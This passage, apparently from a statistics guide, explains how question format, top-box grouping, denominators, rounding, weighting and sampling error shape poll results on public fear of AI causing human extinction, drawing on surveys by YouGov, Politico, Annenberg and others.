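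| Wrote down the three likeliest causes themselves (Britain, 2024) | 42% | 37% | 9% |
| Picked the single likeliest cause from a list (US, April 2023) | 42% | 8% | 4% |

The figure for AI can fall from 46% to 4% without anyone changing their mind, because people can rate every threat as concerning but must leave some out when they can choose only a limited number. Someone who is somewhat concerned about AI but more afraid of nuclear war, climate change and pandemics counts towards the first row and none of the others.

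Results from a list also depend on what else is on it. In August 2025 YouGov offered 1,128 citizens 11 named causes, and AI, combined with robots, again came fifth. Those who gave an answer picked an average of about 2.3 causes, so most people could not have included many lesser worries. If YouGov had left out climate change, some of the 34% who picked it would presumably have picked AI instead. The list also included the bees dying out and a zombie apocalypse, and respondents may take AI less seriously when they see it listed with these.

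Support for policies depends on the alternatives in the same way. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of approaches to the most advanced AI. A ban on more powerful systems got 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. These results are consistent, since voters who prefer standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, would answer this way. Either figure would be misleading if reported as support for a ban without naming the alternative.

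Competition between threats can change which group appears more worried. In the August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. But 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Republicans more choices for other threats. When people rated AI by itself in September 2026, liberals were more concerned than conservatives by 17 points. Some of this reversal is probably a real change in opinion, since the two groups were about equally concerned in 2023. But Rethink Priorities noticed a similar pattern in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction, although the party's manifesto had not mentioned the subject. Rethink Priorities suspected that these voters named AI more often because fewer of them named climate change.

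In that British survey, shown in the third row of the table, 1,452 adults wrote down the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. Rethink Priorities ran it in the summer of 2024, used an AI model to sort the answers into categories, and checked the results by hand. It estimated that 58% of the British public would name climate change, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, and 9% AI. In smaller surveys with the same format, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had found that 7% named AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

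When YouGov gave British people a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI, compared with 9% in the Rethink Priorities survey. The true effect of the list is larger than this difference suggests, because almost everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents picked about two. This gave every cause a better chance of being mentioned in the Rethink Priorities survey. Climate change was mentioned more often there (58% against 38%), but AI was mentioned less often.

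Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or they may think of it and leave it out because it sounds silly. In both cases, a list would make them more likely to choose AI, since it reminds them of AI and implies that it is an acceptable answer. An open question has the opposite fault of missing dangers that people would take seriously if someone mentioned them. It also doesn't measure how likely people think their answers are.

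### Expecting extinction without ranking AI as an issue

In The Argument's 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. The poll also compared AI with ordinary political issues, and only 6% listed it among their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters in the poll thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

These figures imply that about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues (27 − 25), and that about 4% ranked it there without thinking extinction likely (6 − 2). So AI was a top-two issue for about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely (2/27) and about 5% of everyone else (4/73). Rounding makes both shares rough, and they could easily be equal. Voters who said AI would probably wipe out humanity seem to have been about as likely as other voters to consider it a priority.

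One reading is that these opinions are shallow, and that people pick "likely" because the question is in front of them, then forget it by the next one. A person who expected everyone to die would surely rank the cause above petrol prices. About half of a small group lowered their estimates of the danger after AI Impacts showed them counterarguments, which fits this reading. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs hold a milder version, that the danger remains theoretical for voters as long as they don't see AI affecting their own lives.

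The other reading is that voters mean what they say but find other issues more urgent. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in October 2026. A voter who cares about AI but is struggling to pay for rent and medicine could use both of their two choices on the economy and healthcare. Voters may also pick issues on which they expect politicians to achieve something. Jain's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes further than a top-two ranking can support. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* covers a poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other, which suggests that some voters do care.

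Low rankings are a poor measure of how firmly people hold an opinion. In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,200 adults, respondents named the country's most important problem in their own words. In July, fewer than 0.5% named the advancement of computers or technology, and the monthly figure had not exceeded 1% all year. (Anyone who mentioned losing their job to AI may have been counted under unemployment instead.) But only 1% named abortion in July, and few people would call American opinion on abortion shallow. Jain similarly points out that polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly the Supreme Court's decision to do so would hurt Republicans.

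*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), leans towards the idea that extinction is too abstract for most people. The paper cites polls in which around 60% of respondents are concerned about losing control of AI. It also cites a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In a test of campaign messages with 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about jobs and children did best. However, Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for messages that would mobilise the public. A message can fail to mobilise people because they don't believe it, or because they believe it but would rather not think about it. The paper gives the second reason as one of its explanations.

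The British survey by Rethink Priorities is better evidence of shallow opinion than any ranking of political issues. It asked only about causes of extinction, so the cost of living could not have displaced AI from people's answers. People had three spaces to fill, and 91% filled them without mentioning AI. Some may have left it out from embarrassment, although the online form was anonymous. For most of them, AI was probably not among the first things that came to mind.

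## Top-box and bottom-box reporting

The top box is the share of respondents who choose the highest option on the answer scale, and the top-two box is the share who choose either of the two highest. Quinnipiac's 73% for concern about human survival is a top-two box. The bottom box and bottom-two box are the equivalent shares for the lowest options. Net agreement is the share who agree minus the share who disagree.

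The terms come from market research, where customers ticked boxes to rate a product or say whether they would buy it. Companies watched the top box because the people who ticked it often behaved differently from those one step below. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 1995, Thomas Jones and Earl Sasser reported that Xerox's totally satisfied customers were six times as likely as its satisfied customers to buy from it again within 18 months. Combining the two groups would have hidden this difference.

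Xerox could compare customers' top-box answers with sales figures. Pollsters who ask about AI catastrophe use the same boxes but have no such figures, so it is much harder for them to find out whether people who call the destruction of humanity "almost certain" differ in what they do, or even in what they believe, from people who call the risk "significant".

Net agreement, the share who agree minus the share who disagree, can rank results differently from the share who agree alone. In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey, slightly fewer people supported the CAIS statement than agreed with it, but the net figure was higher for support (+36) than for agreement (+33). A net figure also doesn't show how many people took a side. It is +20 both when 60% agree and 40% disagree and when 20% agree and everyone else is neutral.

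Changes look larger in net terms (support minus opposition) because people who switch sides count twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that opposition to new local data centres rose from 48.9% to 60.6% of American adults between early spring and summer 2026, while support fell from 21.3% to 14.4%. Opposition therefore rose by 12 points, while net support fell by 19.

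The word "net" can mislead because survey tables use it for both a combined share and the difference between two shares. On AI's effect on jobs, Annenberg's main table reports a "NET Neg." of 58, the combined percentage expecting a negative effect. Its summary table reports a "Net" of −46.5, the percentage expecting a positive effect minus that 58%.

### One poll, several headlines

From 13 to 15 September 2026, Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reported the three highest answers separately. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported the two lowest. The remaining 15% of respondents gave no answer.

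| Risk | Share | This answer or a higher one | This answer or a lower one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 85% |
| Significant | 20% | 37% | 68% |
| Moderate | 26% | 63% | 48% |
| Small | 15% | 78% | 22% |
| None | 7% | 85% | 7% |

A journalist could accurately report that 17% of Americans think the destruction of humanity is almost certain, that 63% see at least a moderate risk, that 78% see some risk or that only 7% see none. Common Dreams put the 63% in its headline. Sputnik led with the 78% and called it an overwhelming majority. The technology site Futurism ran the most dramatic headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The poll did not ask whether people were terrified, and that majority includes the 26% who chose "moderate".

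None of these headlines used the top-two-box figure of 37%. The claim that a majority of Americans see a serious danger depends entirely on whether "moderate", the middle of five options, counts as serious. On an agree-or-disagree scale the middle option is neutral, and a pollster who counted it as agreement would be criticized. Here the usual cutoff is just below the middle option, so the worried majority includes respondents who have no strong view and settle on "moderate".

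Treating "moderate" as neutral puts 37% of respondents above the middle and 22% below it, a net of +15. Counting it as worry raises the net to +41. The public leans towards seeing a substantial risk under both methods, but only the second method shows a large majority.

The scale is also weighted toward concern, since four of its five options concede some risk. People who ticked an option at random would report some risk 80% of the time and at least a moderate risk 60% of the time. Among the 85% of respondents who gave an answer, 92% reported some risk and 74% reported at least a moderate one. Both figures are clearly higher than random ticking would produce, but by less than readers of the headlines might expect. If the options had been "none", "very small", "small", "moderate" and "significant", random ticking would have put only 40% at "moderate" or above.

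Landymore describes the second-lowest answer as "very small", whereas Sputnik describes the risk only as not large. The difference could matter because, if the option was "very small", someone who thought the risk was small but not very small had to either round down or choose "moderate". Choosing "moderate" would have moved them across the cutoff between the reported groups.

The top box is also ambiguous. Unlike "significant", which describes a risk, "almost certain" describes an event, and journalists have disagreed about which event. In Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, the 17% think that humanity's demise is almost certain. Landymore writes that they are almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out, a much weaker belief. Some respondents may also have read the option this second way.

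Combining answers can also remove a qualification such as "somewhat". In a 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Android Central reported in its headline that most Americans think AI *will* destroy humanity one day. Since 53% is barely a majority, the headline is accurate only if nearly everyone who answered "somewhat likely" counts as believing that it will happen.

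### What happens to the undecided and the decimals

Leaving out the 15% who gave no answer would raise Politico's 63% to 74% (63/85), the top box from 17% to 20% and the bottom box from 7% to 8%. Larger shares rise by more points. Leaving these people out also changes comparisons between groups if a larger share of one group gave no answer.

Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026 provides a real case. It asked 1,330 adults what effect AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 46% expected a negative effect, compared with 47% of light users, who had used it between once and a few times. But 23% of the non-users were unsure, compared with 8% of the light users. Without the unsure, the figures become

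46/77 = 60% of non-users,

47/92 = 51% of light users.

The share of pessimists is similar among users and non-users when the denominator includes everyone in each group, but it is nine points higher among non-users when the denominator includes only people with an opinion. Either denominator is valid, depending on which population the figure is meant to describe.

Rounding causes smaller discrepancies that can look like mistakes. In YouGov's technology survey of early 2026, the 41% who were concerned about the end of the human race comprised 14% who were very concerned and 26% who were somewhat concerned. The total would be correct if, for example, the unrounded shares were 14.4% and 26.3%, because their sum of 40.7% rounds to 41%. Shares printed as 14% and 26% could add up to anything from 39% to 41%, and each further option in the total widens that range by a point.

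The best practice is to add the unrounded shares and round once, as Annenberg does. A few totals will then differ from the sum of the rounded figures. For example, 16% somewhat opposed local data centres and 44% strongly opposed them, but the reported total is 61%. Adding the rounded figures would remove these mismatches but make the totals less accurate.

### Equal totals, different intensity

Two groups can have the same combined share and hold quite different opinions. In Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026, people who used AI a lot and people who never used it were about equally likely to expect it to have a negative effect on jobs, but they differed in how negative they expected the effect to be.

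| AI use in the past month | Very negative | Somewhat negative | Total negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 16% | 58% |
| Light | 32% | 27% | 59% |
| Heavy | 26% | 31% | 57% |

Readers need both the totals and the top box to see how using AI relates to pessimism about jobs. The two would seem unrelated from the totals alone, while non-users would seem far more pessimistic from the top box alone.

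Reporting a single figure can also hide changes over time. Between Quinnipiac University's March and September polls, the top-two box fell while the top box stayed the same, although the questions differed. By contrast, on Annenberg's data-centre question, which did not change, strong opposition grew from 31% to 44% while mild opposition slipped from 18% to 16%, so all the growth in total opposition was at the strong end.

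### How a small shift in opinion moves each box

The ordered probit model, which the political scientists Richard McKelvey and William Zavoina introduced in 1975, helps to explain why different boxes move by different amounts. It treats opinion in a population as a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, along a line from no worry to extreme worry. Thresholds cut the line into segments, one for each answer. If the curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and τₖ is the threshold at which people start to choose option *k* or a higher one, then

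P(*k* or higher) = 1 − Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. Samejima's graded response model has a similar form, but it gives the probabilities for one person, while this version gives the shares in a whole population.

The thresholds for the Politico poll can be calculated from its results. Among those who gave an answer, 8.2% (7/85) saw no risk. A normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has 8.2% of its area below −1.39, so the threshold for "small" is −1.39. The same calculation gives −0.65 for "moderate", 0.16 for "significant" and 0.84 for "almost certain".

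Now suppose everyone becomes slightly more worried, by a fifth of a standard deviation, which shifts the curve but not the thresholds. A person in the middle of the old distribution would move to above 58% of it.

| Measure | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (top box) | 20.0% | 26.1% | +6 |
| At least significant (top-two box) | 43.5% | 51.5% | +8 |
| At least moderate | 74.1% | 80.1% | +6 |
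| Any risk | 91.8% | 94.4% | +3 |

For "at least significant", the calculation is

before: 1 − Φ(0.16) = 43.5%,

after: 1 − Φ(0.16 − 0.20) = 51.5%.

Only people near a threshold cross it, and most people are near the middle of the curve. The reported percentage therefore changes by roughly the size of the shift multiplied by the height of the curve at the threshold. A shift of 0.2 changes it by about 8 points at a threshold of 0.16, where the height is 0.39, but by only about 3 points at −1.39, where the height is 0.15.

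A journalist following the top-two box could announce that a majority of people with an opinion now see at least a significant risk. One following the share who see any risk would probably write that little had changed. Somebody who preferred ratios could point out that the bottom box had shrunk by a third, from 8.2% to 5.6%. All three would be describing the same shift. (A bottom box this small also has a wide relative error, so a real poll might miss the change or exaggerate it.)

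### Which group looks more worried

The choice of cut can also affect how two groups compare. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. But Landymore reports an even split between the two groups among those who answered "almost certain".

A difference in average worry alone would not produce this pattern. If 17% of Trump voters chose "almost certain" and opinions were equally spread out in both groups, the ten-point gap at "moderate" would imply that about 25% of Harris voters chose "almost certain". Trump voters' opinions may therefore be more spread out, with more people at both extremes. Trump voters may also interpret "almost certain" differently, or have skipped the question more often.

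A large enough difference in spread reverses the ranking. In the invented example below, group A has a mean opinion of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.75, so its members are slightly more worried on average and mostly agree with one another. Group B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The example uses the Politico poll's thresholds.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 16% | 26% |
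| At least significant | 47% | 45% |
| At least moderate | 84% | 69% |

Which group is "more worried" depends on the measure. Group B has a much larger share of respondents in the top box, but group A has a much larger share at "moderate" or above. A campaigner recruiting for a protest would want group B, while a politician seeking broad consent to a precaution would do better with group A.

Annenberg's spring survey shows a milder reversal in real data. Light users of AI were more likely than non-users to expect a negative effect on mental health (50% against 47%), but less likely to expect a *very* negative one (25% against 33%). Chance could explain gaps of this size, especially with only 195 non-users.

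### Arguments for and against boxes

The best argument for reporting top-box and bottom-box shares is that people understand them. "Seventeen percent think it almost certain" gives the share of people who hold a particular view, which "the average answer was 3.3 out of 5" does not. An average also requires the pollster to assume that the step from "none" to "small" is as large as the step from "significant" to "almost certain". Counting how many people chose an answer requires no such assumption. Shares can also be more useful for making decisions, since an official who wants to know how many people would object to having no safeguards needs the share above some line, not an average.

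The top-two box is also less sensitive to how people use words like "very" and "strongly". Someone who shifts between "somewhat concerned" and "very concerned" depending on mood changes the top-box figure but not the top-two-box figure.

In a 2006 market research study, Neil Morgan and Lopo Rego compared several customer measures as predictors of companies' later performance. Average satisfaction predicted it best, but the top-two-box score also predicted it well. The result is only loosely relevant to opinions about extinction because the outcome was business performance.

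Against this, merging answers discards information. In 1983 the psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated that reducing a graded measure to two categories costs as much statistical power, meaning the ability to detect a real difference, as discarding between one and two thirds of the sample. The ordered probit model gives similar losses for the Politico scale. If *h* is the height of the curve at the threshold and *p* is the share above it, the information that a single cut provides about a small shift in the mean is

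*h*² / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

For "at least moderate" this is 0.32² / (0.74 × 0.26), or about 0.55, where 1 is a perfect measurement of each person's position on the line. All five answers together provide 0.91, so the single cut keeps about 60% of the information in the five answers. The table expresses this as a number of respondents, starting from 1,000.

| What the pollster analyses | Equivalent number of people with all five answers |
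|---|---|
| Almost certain | 540 |
| At least significant | 690 |
| At least moderate | 600 |
| Any risk | 340 |
| Top-two box minus bottom-two box | 850 |
| Average score from 1 to 5 | Almost 1,000 |

The net measure does much better than any single box because it uses both ends of the scale. Andrew Gelman and David Park found in 2009, for a related problem, that comparing the top quarter or third of a measure with the bottom quarter or third is 80% to 90% as efficient as using every value. The average score loses almost nothing in this calculation, but it would not reveal the difference in spread between groups A and B.

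With a sample of two thousand, a 40% loss is tolerable for many purposes. I think the more serious problem in this field is that researchers can choose the cutoff after seeing the results.

If an analyst compares two groups with identical opinions at all four cuts on the Politico scale, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 16%. The problem grows with finer scales. The statistician Douglas Altman and colleagues showed in 1994 that picking the best-looking cut on a continuous medical measurement can raise the false-alarm rate to about 40%. Even without a test, an advocate can report a small or large percentage by choosing the cut that gives 17% or the one that gives 78%.

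### What a full report should show

Readers can regroup the answers themselves if the pollster publishes the share for every answer, including "don't know", along with the exact question and the options in the order respondents saw them. They need the same detail for each group of respondents. A table with only the combined share for Harris and Trump voters would have hidden the even split in the top box. Pollsters should also state the denominator, add shares before rounding them, and say whether they chose the headline grouping before seeing the results.

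Annenberg's report comes close to this standard. It gives the full distribution of answers to every question, by party, age and use of AI, with the number of people in each group. It also defines its totals and reports changes between the two surveys with confidence intervals.

A news report has less space, but Politico's five shares, and the share who gave no answer, would fit in two sentences.

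## Sampling error of a single percentage

Seven percent of respondents in Politico's poll saw no risk that AI could destroy humanity. If Public First had repeated the poll in the same week with 2,064 different people, the figure might easily have been 6% or 8%. When a pollster selects people at random, a formula gives the typical size of this sampling error.

### Repeating the poll

Suppose half of all adults are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and a pollster asks 100 random adults whether they are. A result of 46% or 53% would not be surprising. If the pollster repeated the poll thousands of times with fresh samples, the results would cluster around 50% in roughly the shape of a normal curve. The standard error is the standard deviation of those results.

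To calculate it, count a concerned person as 1 and anyone else as 0. If *p* is the true share who are concerned, the average score in the population is also *p*. A random person scores 1 with probability *p*, which is 1 − *p* above the average, and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, which is *p* below it. The variance is the average squared distance:

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The variances of independent answers add up, so the total score of *n* people has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* to get a share divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root:

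standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

With 100 people and a true share of 50%, the formula gives √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. On a normal curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so 95% of the repeated polls would come within 1.96 × 5 = 9.8 points of the true share, and this distance is called the margin of error. A real pollster runs the poll only once and doesn't know *p*, so pollsters usually put the observed share into the formula instead. The 95% confidence interval runs from the observed share minus the margin of error to the observed share plus the margin of error.

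| Respondents | Standard error at 50% (points) | Margin of error at 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many people, as the rows for 500 and 2,000 show. The formula does not include population size, so a random sample of 1,000 people is about as precise for the United States as for the Netherlands.

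Pollsters normally quote the margin at 50%, where it is largest. With 1,000 respondents, the margin is 3.1 points for a result of 50% but only 1.9 points for a result of 10%. But the margin is larger relative to the result when the percentage is small. If Politico's sample had been a simple random one, the margin on the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk would have been 2.1 points, about a thirtieth of the figure. The margin on the 7% who saw none would have been 1.1 points, about a sixth of the figure.

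About two thirds of repeated polls would miss the true percentage by less than half the margin of error, but one in 20 would miss it by more than the whole margin. A pollster who publishes 40 percentages should therefore expect about two of them to be off by more than the margin, and can't know which two.

### Small boxes

The usual formula works badly when few people choose an answer. Suppose that 7 of 100 respondents choose the bottom box. The formula gives an interval from 2% to 12%, and both ends are too low. If the true share were 2%, a random sample of 100 would include seven or more such people only about 0.4% of the time. If it were 13%, a sample would include seven or fewer about 4% of the time. The interval therefore includes 2% but excludes 13%, which fits the result much better.

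The problem comes from using the observed 7% to calculate the standard error, which really depends on the true share. It is 1.4 points if the true share is 2% and 3.4 points if it is 13%. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed giving each possible true share its own standard error, and keeping every share that is within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed result. The limits of his interval are

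[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed share and *z* is 1.96. For 7 of 100 people this is

(0.070 + 0.019 ± 0.054) / 1.038,

or about 3.4% to 13.7%. The interval extends further above 7% than below it because larger true shares, up to 50%, have larger standard errors. As NIST's *Confidence intervals* points out, its lower limit also can't be negative. The usual formula gives a lower limit of −0.7% when 2 of 100 people choose an option.

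*Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) offers a shortcut. The pollster adds four imaginary respondents, two who gave the answer being measured and two who did not, and then applies the usual formula. Seven of 100 becomes 9 of 104, and the interval is 3.3% to 14.1%, close to Wilson's.

They also calculated how often each 95% interval actually contains the true share, averaged over all possible shares. With 100 respondents, the usual interval contains it 92% of the time and Wilson's 95%. With 30 respondents, the usual interval contains it about 88% of the time and Wilson's still 95%. The usual interval falls furthest below these averages when the true share is near 0% or 100%.

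Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, simulated 9,900 combinations of sample size and true share, with samples of up to 100 people. The usual interval contained the true share at least 95% of the time in about 14% of the combinations, Wilson's in 61% and the four-person shortcut in 75%. This test is strict, because an interval that contains the true share 94.9% of the time fails. Wilson's interval does badly in some cases, such as with 100 respondents and a true share of about 0.2%, where it contains the true share only 84% of the time. Still, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend it as one of two methods for small samples, and call the performance of the usual interval "chaotic".

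The choice of formula matters little once enough respondents choose an answer. About 144 of Politico's 2,064 respondents saw no risk, and for that share the usual formula gives an interval of 5.9% to 8.1%, while Wilson's gives 6.0% to 8.2%.

If nobody chooses an option, the usual formula gives 0% plus or minus zero, as if the pollster had established that no such person exists. The rule of three gives a more sensible upper limit of 3/*n*, which is 3% for a sample of 100. The rule comes from finding the true share at which an empty box would have a 5% chance of occurring:

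(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true share is 3%, the chance that 100 random people would all choose something else is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. Wilson's upper limit is slightly higher, at 3.7%, because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples of more than 30.

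### Weights and the design effect

The formulas so far assume that every respondent counts equally. If a pollster counts one person three times, the chance error from having reached that person instead of a similar one is also tripled. Weighting therefore usually increases random error. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design multiply the variance, compared with a simple random sample. The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the design effect. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

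The statistician Leslie Kish found an approximation that needs only the weights:

design effect ≈ 1 + (standard deviation of weights / mean of weights)².

In the invented sample used earlier, the 60 men each had a weight of 0.83 and the 40 women a weight of 1.25. The mean weight is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.20, so the design effect is

1 + 0.20² = 1.04,

and the 100 people are worth about 96. Mild weights like these cost very little. If one respondent in five had a weight of 2.9 and the others had weights of 0.525, the standard deviation would be 0.95 and the design effect about 1.9. A sample of 1,000 would then be worth only about 525.

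Kish's approximation gives one number for the whole poll, although the true effect differs from question to question. Weighting usually increases random error. It can reduce the error if the weights are strongly related to the answers, according to Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*. Pew tested raking, a common method that adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait after another until all the traits match. In samples of 2,000, the average margin of error was 1.3 points without weights and 1.9 points with raking. To calculate Wilson's interval for a weighted poll, the pollster can use the effective sample size in place of *n*.

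### Two published margins

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. A few months earlier, YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 adult citizens about AI causing the end of the human race and gave a margin of about 4 points. The table compares both margins with those given by the formula for an unweighted sample, and adds Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll.

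| Poll | Respondents | Published margin | Margin from the unweighted formula | Implied design effect | Implied effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2,000 |
| YouGov, June 2025 | 1,112 | about 4 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 600 |
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 780 |

The implied design effect is the squared ratio of the reported margin to the margin for a simple random sample. For YouGov it is (4/2.9)², or about 1.9. This is a rough estimate because YouGov rounded its margin. The unrounded margin could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 points, which would put the effective sample between about 470 and 780.

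Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, so its design effect is almost certainly above 1, but the published margin leaves it out. If the design effect were the same as YouGov's, the margin would be about 3.0 points. The published margins make the Future of Life Institute's survey look almost twice as precise as YouGov's, mostly because they were calculated with different formulas. With the unweighted formula for both, the margins would be 2.2 points for the Institute's survey and 2.9 for YouGov's.

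An effective sample size also gives the margin for results other than 50%. In YouGov's poll, 16% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. With an effective sample of 600, the margin is 2.9 points for the 16% and 4.0 points for the combined 43%. For Quinnipiac's 73%, the margin falls from the published 3.5 points to about 3.1.

### Subgroups

The published margin applies to the whole sample. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (American Association for Public Opinion Research, 2023) gives the example of a poll of 1,000 adults that includes 200 Hispanics. The margin is about 3 points for all adults but 6.9 points for the Hispanic respondents.

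Smaller polls quickly become too imprecise to be useful when their results are split into subgroups. Suppose that a poll of 300 people includes 60 under the age of 30, and 36 of these (60%) are concerned about extinction from AI. The margin of error at 50% is 5.7 points for the whole sample and 12.7 points for the young respondents. The interval around their 60% runs from about 48% to 72%, so the pollster cannot tell whether most young people are concerned. If weighting has a design effect of 1.9 within this group, the effective sample size falls from 60 to about 32 and the interval widens to between 43% and 77%. If the pollster looks only at young women, of whom there may be 30, the margin at 50% is 18 points even before weighting.

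Percentages are even less reliable when few people in a small group choose an answer. If 4 of the 60 choose the bottom box, the poll will report 7%, but the Wilson interval runs from 2.6% to 15.9%. Two more people would have raised the figure to 10%.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Bryson Gillette grouped respondents by how much they knew about what AI can already do. The lowest group held 15% of respondents, or about 300 people, and 48% of them called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The unweighted margin of error on that figure is 5.7 points, more than twice the 2.2 points published for the full sample. Bryson Gillette does warn that the margin is higher for subsamples.

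To get the margin of error for young adults in the poll of 300 down to 5.7 points, the pollster would need to interview 300 young adults. This means either increasing the whole sample to 1,500 or interviewing extra young adults and giving them lower weights in the total. The second option is cheaper, but the unequal weights raise the design effect for the whole sample.

### A margin of error without random selection

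The formulas above depend on random selection, but YouGov's respondents came from an opt-in panel. According to AAPOR's explainer, the margin of sampling error "does not apply" to such polls.

YouGov's 4-point margin of error must therefore rest on a model of what would happen if the company repeated the survey. Pew Research Center calls a figure of this kind a "modeled" margin of error. In its own calculations, Pew treated each survey as something like a simple random sample of the company's panel, and warned that this may understate how much results would vary if the surveys were actually repeated.

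That assumption covers only the variation between samples from the same panel. To treat the interval as one for the public, the pollster must also assume that weighting has removed any difference between the panel and the rest of the public, leaving the estimate approximately unbiased. Otherwise, the interval could have the right width but be centred on the wrong number.

AAPOR (2016) describes four common ways to calculate precision for opt-in samples:

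- The pollster can use the formula for a simple random sample, with or without Kish's correction.
- Taylor series linearisation replaces the weighted estimate with a simpler approximation whose variance is easier to calculate.
- In a bootstrap, the pollster draws several hundred new samples from the existing respondents, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. The spread of the resulting percentages indicates the random error.
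- A Bayesian credible interval combines the answers with earlier information, such as previous polls. It has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is correct.

All four rely on the estimate being approximately unbiased. A bootstrap can't test that assumption because it only reuses people already in the sample. If panel members resemble one another more than members of the public do, the new samples will also be too similar, and the margin will be too small.

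In 2010, an AAPOR task force called it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample. In 2015, AAPOR decided to allow measures of precision for these samples if the pollster explained them. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) now requires a detailed description of how the pollster specified the model, validated its assumptions and calculated the result. A pollster who doesn't provide this should give no measure of precision, state that the sample is a non-probability one and explain how that may affect the conclusions. For probability samples, the pollster has to report the sampling error and discuss whether it includes the design effect.

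The methods notes for the two 2025 surveys would not meet this standard on their own. In its note, YouGov identifies the panel as opt-in and lists the weighting variables, but doesn't explain the model behind the 4 points or how it validated that model. Bryson Gillette describes all respondents in its note as "randomly selected" and reached by text message and through a panel, but doesn't specify whether the panel was opt-in. If it was, a random draw from it would be a random sample of the panel's members, not of the public.

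Pollsters still disagree about whether to publish margins of sampling error for surveys that include opt-in respondents. At AAPOR's conference in May 2026, Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, urged people who buy opt-in surveys to reject claims of a calculable margin of sampling error. He quoted the survey project CHIP50, which concedes that confidence intervals are "technically inappropriate" for non-probability samples but follows common practice by using them. NORC (2025) considers standard margins reasonable for samples that combine its random panel with opt-in respondents, but acknowledges that statisticians have not agreed on a method.

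The best argument for publishing the margin is that many probability polls depend on a similar assumption. AP-NORC's July 2026 poll had a response rate of 7.4% and also relied on weighting to correct for the people it missed. AAPOR makes this comparison in its guidance and recommends that pollsters with low response rates state their assumptions too. Without a margin, readers may also not realise that a percentage based on 60 people is much less certain than one based on 2,000.

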